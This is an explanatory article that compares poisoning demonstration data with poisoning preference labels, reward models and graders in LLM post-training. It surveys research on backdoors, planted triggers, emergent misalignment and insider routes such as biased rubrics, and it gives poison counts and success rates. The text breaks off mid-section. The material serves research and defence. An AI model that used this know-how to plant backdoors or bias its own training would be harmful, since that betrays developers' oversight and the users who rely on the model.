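# Poisoning reward models, graders and preference data compared with poisoning demonstration data

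## How demonstrations, preferences and rewards train a model

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline harmful requests. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant using demonstration data and judgements. Demonstration data pairs prompts with responses that the model learns to reproduce. Judgements are assessments of how good a response is, such as a person's choice between two answers, a numerical score from another model, or a pass or fail from a program.

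Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training material to change how the finished model behaves. An attacker who corrupts a demonstration writes the words that the model will copy, while one who corrupts a judgement depends on later training to turn a bad score into bad behaviour. How much poison an attack needs depends largely on this difference, which is easiest to see by following one prompt through post-training, such as a user asking how to treat a minor burn.

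### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each demonstrated response. Each demonstration in the dataset pairs a prompt, such as the burn question, with a good answer (cool running water, then a loose covering). Human contractors used to write these answers. Stronger language models now write most of them, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

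Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi$ the policy, meaning the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The loss for one demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss at each position in the response is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token the demonstrator wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. Developers mask out the prompt, so the sum covers only the response and the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

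This formula doesn't measure the quality of a response. If a poisoned demonstration recommends butter for the burn, the update pushes the model towards that answer, even if the model would never have suggested butter by itself. The attacker controls both the prompt and the response.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Next the developer collects judgements. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the burn question, and an annotator marks the better one to create a preference pair. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) models its attacker on the annotators in an earlier project at the AI company Anthropic, where one person both wrote the prompt and chose the better response. A dishonest annotator can write any prompt and attach any label, but cannot mark a response recommending butter as the better one unless the model produces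 such a response. A supplier who delivers finished pairs can also control what the responses say.

The pairs then train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a response. The training rule rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ at

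$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

When the two responses score equally, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

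Flipping a label swaps $y_c$ and $y_r$, so training on the pair pushes their scores in the opposite direction. Unflipped pairs on similar prompts push the scores back. The reward model therefore learns a compromise, unless something in the prompt, such as a trigger, distinguishes the flipped pairs from the rest.

### Reinforcement learning

From here on the policy writes its own answers. The developer draws a prompt, the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is on-policy training: the model learns from text that it has just produced. The objective, as Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write it, is in essence

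$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gives a response once in a thousand attempts, a policy that gives it almost every time incurs a penalty of about $6.9\beta$, since 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one reason for the penalty: the preference pairs came from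 the SFT model, so a policy that stays close to it also stays close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Lambert lists several teams that dropped the penalty from long training runs on reasoning tasks.

In this objective, the policy generates the response ($y \sim \pi$), whereas in the supervised loss $y$ comes from a file that the attacker may have edited. The reward model supplies the score, so an annotator who flipped labels earlier supplies neither the response nor the score. The annotator's prompts may still be used, however. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses them at this stage, and they call the assumption crucial. If the developer drew fresh prompts instead, the trigger would normally never appear during reinforcement learning, and the policy would get no reward for responding to it. The assumption is plausible but hard to check from outside. According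 to Lambert, OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, gives a figure of 31,000 prompts for this stage but doesn't document whether any of them came from earlier stages.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the stored pairs, without a reward model or sampling. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. A false label on the burn question therefore affects the policy directly, through text already in the dataset.

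Other developers keep reinforcement learning but replace the reward model with a grader, which scores responses without having learned from that run's preference pairs. A grader may be a language model with written instructions, often a rubric, which lists weighted criteria for a particular prompt. For the burn question, one criterion might be that the answer recommends cooling the skin. A grader may also be a program. A program can't check first-aid advice very well, but it can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, which gives a verifiable reward. The Allen Institute for AI used verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts for its model Tülu 3 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon used them on a far larger scale to train its reasoning model R1.

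Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it scores responses by rule and takes in no outside preference labels. This is true of rule-based rewards when there is a central trainer whom everyone trusts. But the robustness comes from the rule, not from GRPO, which is only a way of comparing responses to the same prompt and also works with a learned reward model. Rule-based rewards also still depend on people to supply the problems, the stored answers and the checking code.

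The table sets out who can write what. Its third column describes someone outside the developer, such as a contractor or a data vendor.

| Stage | What steers the model | What an outsider can write | What an insider may also change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The demonstrated response | Prompt and response | Selection and filtering of the whole dataset |
| Reward model training | The label on each pair | Prompt and label, seldom the responses | Instructions to annotators, or to a model that labels in their place |
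| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The reward model's score for the policy's own response | At most the prompt, if the developer reuses it | The reward model, any extra reward terms, the prompt set, $\beta$ |
| DPO | The label on each stored pair | Prompt and label, and the responses too if the outsider supplies whole pairs | The labelling rule and the source of the responses |
| Reinforcement learning with a grader | The grader's score for the policy's own response | Problems and stored answers, if they come from outside | Grader instructions, rubric weights, checking code |

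### The annotator and the insider

In most of the research, the attacker is an outside annotator. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, and that an adversary could become one. They add that the practical feasibility of this is much less well studied than that of planting text on the public web. Lambert describes how developers buy preference data. The developer and vendor agree on detailed labelling instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. The developer expects to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. An annotator in that system controls only some of the labels, and can corrupt more of the dataset only by doing more of the work or recruiting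 others.

An insider is a person or AI system with legitimate access to training data, reward code or grader instructions. An insider's influence need not depend on how many examples they can corrupt, because they can affect training through choices that leave no corrupted examples in a dataset to count. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model produces preference labels by comparing two responses against a written principle, so a single sentence in the list of principles can affect every label made under it. Similarly, the weight on a rubric criterion affects the score of every response graded with that rubric. An insider can also influence training without changing how responses are labelled or scored, for example by choosing which saved version of the model goes forward. Another way is to set the filter that selects training problems. Lambert reports that many teams restrict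 reinforcement learning to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

### What counts as success, and how much poison is a lot

Most experiments in this field try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns to show only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model looks normal in them. A backdoor is universal if its trigger also works on prompts and topics absent from the poisoned data. A narrow backdoor might make the model give bad advice only about burns, such as treating them with butter, while a universal one would bring out bad medical advice of every sort. An insider may not want a trigger at all and could instead bias a rubric, which shifts behaviour wherever the rubric applies.

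The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour. For a backdoor,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ adds the trigger to a test prompt and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of unwanted responses. (Strictly, $\pi(\mathcal{T}(x))$ is a response drawn from the policy.) Somebody has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal{B}$, and practice differs. Sanderson and colleagues inspected responses by hand; Souly and colleagues, in their fine-tuning experiments, had a language model sort them into compliance and refusal. Rando and Tramèr judged their final models by something else again, the scores that an unpoisoned reward model gave to responses with and without the trigger. An average drop in score does not translate into a percentage of successful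 attacks, so the headline numbers of these papers do not line up directly.

The amount of poison is even harder to compare. Papers usually report a poison fraction, which is the number of corrupted examples divided by the number of all examples in a named dataset. The same 200 corrupted examples make up 2% of a dataset of 10,000 and 0.02% of a dataset of a million, although the attacker does the same work in both cases. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The percentages differ by a factor of about 20, even though the number of poisoned documents is the same.

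The choice of denominator can mislead even within one experiment. Sanderson and colleagues define their poison ratio as a share of the whole dataset at each stage. For SFT, however, they trained on 24,500 examples but computed the ratio over only the 4,500 that showed the model refusing a harmful request. Their "2%" is therefore 90 examples, or 0.37% of the SFT data. Rando and Tramèr worked with about 42,500 preference pairs, so 5% in their paper means roughly 2,100 pairs. That percentage is two and a half times Sanderson and colleagues' 2%, but the count is more than twenty times as large. Reporting counts also makes errors easier to catch. Rando and Tramèr give their smallest dose as 0.05% in one line, but the 212 pairs printed next to it show that they meant 0.5%.

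Counts of corrupted examples can also mislead, because one example can enter training more than once. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a single ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. OpenAI averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs so that heavily ranked prompts would not dominate. In SFT, the model typically passes over the data once or twice. With verifiable rewards, Lambert writes, it may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, each time sampling new responses for the grader to score. One wrong stored answer, counted as a single corrupted example, can then misdirect thousands of updates.

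## Poisoning demonstration data

Supervised training is the attacker's easy case, because the loss acts on whatever text the demonstrations contain, however unlikely the model was to write it. Suppose a poisoned answer to the burn question has the word "butter" at a point where the policy gives that word a probability of 0.001. The policy computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If $z$ is the logit of the demonstrated token and $p$ is its probability, the slope of the loss on that token is

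$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

Training moves the logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so the upward push on "butter" is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. If the policy already gave the word a probability of 0.9, the push would be 0.1. The push is therefore largest where the model was least likely to write the attacker's text.

A single update changes the probability only a little, so the attacker still needs multiple poisoned examples. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how many.

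### Early attacks on instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is SFT on many different tasks, each phrased as a written instruction. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model judge any text containing a chosen name as positive, even in tasks the attacker had not poisoned. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. With 100 falsely labelled poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name, drawn from thirteen tasks absent from training. When all the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

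The model saw each of the 100 poisoned examples ten times, because training ran for ten epochs, or full passes over the data. After two epochs the misjudgement rate was only 21.4%. The poisoned examples were outliers, and the model learned them more slowly than the ordinary data, so they still had a high loss early in training. Deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two epochs therefore removed half of the poison. Retraining on the rest cut the misjudgement rate to 35.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. After six epochs, the team would have had to delete 53.2% of the data to remove the same amount of poison.

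Wan and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned examples did more damage when spread over more training tasks. They tried to ruin the model's output on any task when the trigger appeared, using 756 poisoned examples each time. When the examples were concentrated in two training tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost when the trigger appeared. When they were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

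In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) poisoned training data to give models a general tendency that needed no trigger, either to mention a fast-food brand or to refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. They trained models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples, of which they poisoned 1% to 10% (520 to 5,200). They then tested the models on about 15,000 instructions from a different source. The models mentioned the brand more often as the share of poisoned examples increased, and their writing remained fluent.

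In both projects, the researchers added poison to a dataset of fixed size. The number and fraction of poisoned examples rose together, so the researchers could not tell which mattered.

### A near-constant count in pretraining

Souly and colleagues separated the two by varying the amount of clean data. Most of their evidence comes from pretraining, which uses the same next-token loss as SFT but applies it to whole documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

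The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

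The same team then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original run. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new training data. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs reached similar success rates, whatever the percentage. But a model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and when the team put more poison in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. If so, the number of poisoned documents is a good proxy for the number of these updates only when the poison is spread thinly.

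These results cover backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or change language. Souly and colleagues did not attempt a backdoor for harmful requests in pretraining, because a base model already continues harmful text, so the attack would have been invisible until after safety training. They also did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives post-training. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

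More complex behaviours may also take more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on models trained through pretraining, SFT, DPO and GRPO. With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, the backdoor appeared on 20% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. At 0.01% and below, it appeared on at most 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and it is unclear whether the complexity of the behaviour or the long post-training explains the low rates.

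### The count in fine-tuning

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor closer to a real safety failure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

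They repeated the work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, with both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted an equation to these runs. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

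$$\text{ASR}(k,n) \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \approx \frac{1}{\ln(1/0.9)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{ASR})}\right).$$

The dataset size is inside two logarithms, so it has very little influence. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required poison by about 17%, which makes the requirement near-constant rather than strictly constant. The equation is less reliable for the counts themselves. It predicts 32 and 37, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, perhaps because of rounding in the constant 0.9 (which doesn't affect the 17%). The team also warns that other equations could fit the same data.

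The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on other settings. In the same German experiment, with 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the whole model. Average attack success rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24. Between those two counts, the result depended partly on which examples the random draw had picked.

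Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed far more poisoned examples. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to take an extra, harmful action when a trigger appeared, using different amounts of poisoned and clean data across 161 runs. They counted the backdoor as installed when it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

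The number of poisoned examples required differs by a factor of more than 30 between the adapters and the agents. The number is near-constant only in the sense that adding clean data hardly changes it for a given attack on a given set-up. It doesn't follow that 250 examples, or any other number, will suffice for attacks in general.

### Whether count or fraction governs

Before Souly and colleagues, research on pretraining attacks generally assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned documents is the right measure, and the evidence supports this for backdoors. For behaviour without a trigger, there is good reason to expect the fraction to matter.

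A simplified version of the burn example shows why. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the training answers to burn questions recommend butter, and that nothing in the questions distinguishes these cases from the others. If the model recommends butter with probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-f\log q-(1-f)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=f$. A model that fits the data well will recommend butter about 2% of the time if 2% of the answers do. Each extra clean answer lowers that figure. Now suppose that every poisoned question contains a trigger and no clean question does. Among questions with the trigger, all of the answers recommend butter, so the best value of $q$ there is 1, however many clean examples the dataset contains. The clean data can't argue against the poison, because it never covers the same case. What remains to be settled is whether the model meets enough poisoned examples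 to learn the association, and that is a matter of count.

Real models generalize from one kind of prompt to another, so the separation is never this complete, and the choice of clean data matters. In the Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned requests. The hundredfold increase was in unrelated, harmless data, so the experiments don't show whether many more refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

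Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of directly contrasting data, using clean examples of the same kinds of task without the trigger. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones did not prevent it, though they varied the amount of clean data only about fourfold. The ratio of clean to poisoned examples determined whether the model learned to withhold the behaviour when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

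There is less evidence on untriggered changes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines poison in public online discussions that favours one of two rival entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, preference for the favoured entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the pretraining tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew steadily with the dose and showed no sign of the sharp threshold seen with backdoors. This is consistent with the effect depending on the fraction of poison in the data, but it can't establish that, because adding poison at a given model size raises both its fraction and its count.

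### Larger models

Whether larger models are easier to poison depends on what the attacker wants them to learn. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, testing 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. One poisoned set taught the model to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile to a particular politician, and a third to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted the first score from the second.

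Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. For harmful requests, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 to the score after five epochs, if the team's regression uses the natural logarithm. The trend was also statistically significant for political hostility. For the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger, the trend was in the same direction but weaker, and not statistically significant ($p=0.13$). In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models probably learned less. Bowen and colleagues could not say whether the small Gemma-2 models were unusually vulnerable or the large ones unusually robust. Without that series, the code backdoor trend was also significant after five epochs.

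Other results on model size are just as mixed. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, larger models were more easily taught to judge a name favourably, but the attack meant to ruin a model's output harmed the largest model least, lowering its scores by 25 points, compared with 37 for the smallest. Shu and colleagues found that larger models more readily learned to mention a planted brand, but the middle-sized model learned to refuse fastest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, SFT on clean data left about 40% of the planted preference in the smallest model and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

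The flat trend in pretraining also needs careful interpretation, because model size and clean data grew together in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. Runs with half and double the data suggest that any dilution was small, but they covered only the two smallest model sizes. No model in the pretraining experiments was larger than 13 billion parameters.

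### From a trigger to a change in conduct

Most of these attacks taught a narrow behaviour that the attacker could specify completely in advance, such as switching to a particular language or assigning a particular label. The closest example of a broad change in behaviour from supervised training is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad material, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated questions.

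*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice in several domains. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, how broadly the model misbehaved depended on the fraction that was incorrect. Further fine-tuning on only 200 good examples suppressed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. From these results, a broad change in behaviour looks harder than a trigger to plant with a small amount of poison, and easier to undo.

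*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second half of that. Models were fine-tuned on recipes in which the fish dishes, 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were harmless. The fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at any of these fractions, but they did give them in contexts related to fish or the sea, and more often as the fraction rose. The models had learned from the harmless recipes to behave well in other contexts, so fish became a trigger even though no one had added one to the prompts. A developer who tests only with general questions could therefore conclude that the problem had been fixed when it was only hidden.

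Even this falls short of acquiring a goal. A model with a goal would have to work out how to pursue it in situations that no demonstration covered, and act accordingly. Wan and colleagues' backdoor carried over to thirteen new tasks, but that is not enough, because each called for the same favourable verdict. One model that Shu and colleagues trained to mention an American fast-food chain put the chain first when asked for Sweden's most famous companies. Asked for bad ideas for a cologne, it suggested the smell of the chain's breakfast sandwich. It had learned to bring up the name, apparently regardless of whether doing so would help the company.

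## Poisoning preference labels and the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested what an attacker can achieve by labelling responses without writing them. The false labels must first corrupt the reward model, which must then change the policy. In their experiments, about 200 false labels seriously damaged the reward model, but changing the policy took about 2,100.

### Corrupting the reward model

They used about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, in which annotators had chosen the more harmless of two responses. To simulate a dishonest annotator, they picked pairs at random, added a trigger word to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response was labeled as better. They wanted a universal backdoor, which would make the model comply with any harmful request that contained the trigger. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion and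 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

A reward model ranks a test pair correctly when it gives the harmless response the higher score. Rando and Tramèr measured accuracy on about 2,200 test pairs, first with the original prompts and then with the trigger added to every prompt.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
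|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

At 50% accuracy, the reward model would favour harmless and harmful responses equally often. With 212 poisoned pairs, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 42.5%, so the trigger made it favour harmful responses slightly more often than harmless ones. This is well short of a complete reversal, which would give 25.6% for a model that ranks 74.4% of ordinary pairs correctly. With 5% poison, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 28.2%, close to a complete reversal, which is why doubling the poison to 10% had almost no further effect.

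Accuracy also doesn't measure the gap between two scores, which matters because PPO trains on the scores themselves. Rando and Tramèr compared the gaps with and without the trigger and found that the reversal grew stronger as they added poison. The trigger increasingly reversed even the pairs whose scores were furthest apart without it.

So few labels were enough because the trigger separates the false labels from the honest ones, just as it separates poisoned demonstrations from clean ones. Without a trigger, the honest labels would offer strong protection. If a fraction $f$ of the labels on similar pairs are false, the loss is smallest when the better response outscores the worse one by

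$$d=\log\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

The loss is lowest when the reward gap $d$ is 2.9 points with 5% false labels and 1.4 points with 20%, and this best value of $d$ becomes negative only when false labels outnumber true ones. On triggered pairs every label is false, so the loss keeps falling as $d$ becomes more negative. A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary pairs would see nothing wrong, even if 10% of the training pairs were poisoned.

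Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token long, gave similar results. The choice of which pairs to poison also made little difference. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harm between the two responses, and separately tried poisoning only conversations about murder. At 0.5% poison, both attacks were weaker than random selection, with accuracies of 49.1% and 54.4%. At 3%, both were stronger, with accuracies of 29.0% and 30.2% against 38.2% for random selection.

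### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models. They generated responses to 224 test prompts, each with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with an unpoisoned reward model after removing the trigger from the prompts.

At both sizes, the universal backdoor appeared when 5% of the pairs were poisoned and grew stronger at 10%. It was absent at 4%, although the reward model's preferences on triggered pairs had already almost fully reversed. The reward model's accuracy on those pairs was 30.4% at 4% poison and 28.2% at 5%. A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the policy will learn from it.

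Adding more poisoned pairs makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings. It also adds triggered prompts to PPO training, which gives the policy more chances to produce a harmful response and receive a high score. Rando and Tramèr mention both effects, but their main experiment can't separate them because each additional pair contributes to both.

They varied the set-up at 3% poison, a dose at which the standard attack failed:

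- **Two epochs of PPO instead of one.** The backdoor appeared, but it was weaker than with 5% poison and one epoch.
- **Poison on a single topic.** When all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, the backdoor worked on that topic but carried over only to a limited extent to others.
- **Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness.** This didn't help the backdoor to generalize. The researchers had suspected that training for harmlessness alone might simply teach the policy to avoid answering.

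Rando and Tramèr infer from the two-epoch result that the poison fraction matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. Over two passes through about 1,280 poisoned prompts, the policy encountered poison some 2,550 times, more than the 2,100 in the successful run at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the two runs also used different reward models. The reward model trained with 3% poison still ranked 38.2% of triggered pairs correctly, ten percentage points more than the one trained with 5%, and this difference alone could explain the weaker backdoor.

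When the poison covered only one topic, murder, it reversed the reward model's rankings across the general test set, but the policy trained on those rewards misbehaved mainly on requests about murder. The policy generalized less than the reward model, probably because the trigger appeared during PPO only in prompts about murder.

Even the successful backdoors produced crude text. In sample responses that Rando and Tramèr published, the policies trained with 10% poison answered harmful requests with only an ellipsis when the trigger was absent, and with a few words of agreement or encouragement when it was present. An unpoisoned reward model gives these short agreements a low score, which counts towards the attack's success, but they would be of little use to someone who wanted detailed instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced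 poor text.

### The control with supervised training alone

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B policies on the poisoned data by SFT alone, using the preferred responses as demonstrations. Poisoning 5% or 10% of the data did not produce a universal backdoor. They conclude that PPO spread the behaviour to new prompts and topics.

This complicates the claim that demonstrations are easier to poison. For this goal and with this data, 4,253 poisoned pairs failed when the developer used only SFT, while about 2,100 succeeded when PPO followed. PPO made the attack possible, though it also meant that the attack needed many poisoned pairs.

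The control does not rule out producing such a backdoor with SFT. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor for harmful requests by SFT alone, but in a model that had already learned to refuse them, whereas Rando and Tramèr started from a base model. The poisoned responses may also have been weaker, because swapping the labels on a random pair promotes the response an annotator had rejected, which may be only slightly worse than the other. An attacker who writes demonstrations can make every one fully compliant.

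### What the attack assumes

The 5% figure depends on several assumptions about the developer. The most important is that PPO reuses the prompts from the preference data, because otherwise the trigger would never appear during the policy's training.

The attack also assumes that nobody checks the labels. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write each prompt and another rank the responses. A dishonest annotator's triggered prompt would then usually go to an honest colleague, who would label it correctly. Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't expose the attack, because annotators are supposed to write harmful prompts for this kind of data.

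Labels are hard to check because honest annotators often disagree about which response is less harmful. Rando and Tramèr suggest, without testing the idea, that this disagreement might also partly explain why the policy resisted the attack, since the training method has to tolerate noisy labels anyway.

Two features of the experiment may have shifted the 5% threshold in opposite directions. The poisoned responses also entered SFT, so the policy had already seen triggered prompts with harmful answers before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but the 5% threshold comes from models that had the poison in both stages. The responses in the dataset came from Anthropic's models, not Llama 2. A real annotator could try out prompts on the model under attack and keep those that drew the most harmful answers, which might reduce the amount of poisoned data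 needed.

### Promoting or disparaging a name

Other researchers have poisoned preference data for goals that need no trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asked. Their attacker contributes complete preference pairs to a public dataset, and so controls both the responses and the labels.

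They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 pairs based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to a dataset of 44,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model wrote the poisoned responses by reworking good existing answers. They also used the responses containing the mention the attacker wanted in SFT, for 5.1% of the Reddit prompts and 2.3% of the Anthropic ones.

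The poisoned reward models easily learned the attacker's preference. On the Reddit data, they scored the poisoned response above the original preferred one in 90% of test pairs, compared with 65% for unpoisoned reward models. On the Anthropic data, the figures were 88% and 22%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't change.

Instead of PPO, Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N. The policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the policy trains on the picks by SFT. They repeated this for three rounds. If the policy produces the wanted kind of response with probability $p$, the chance that the reward model finds at least one in a batch is

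$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

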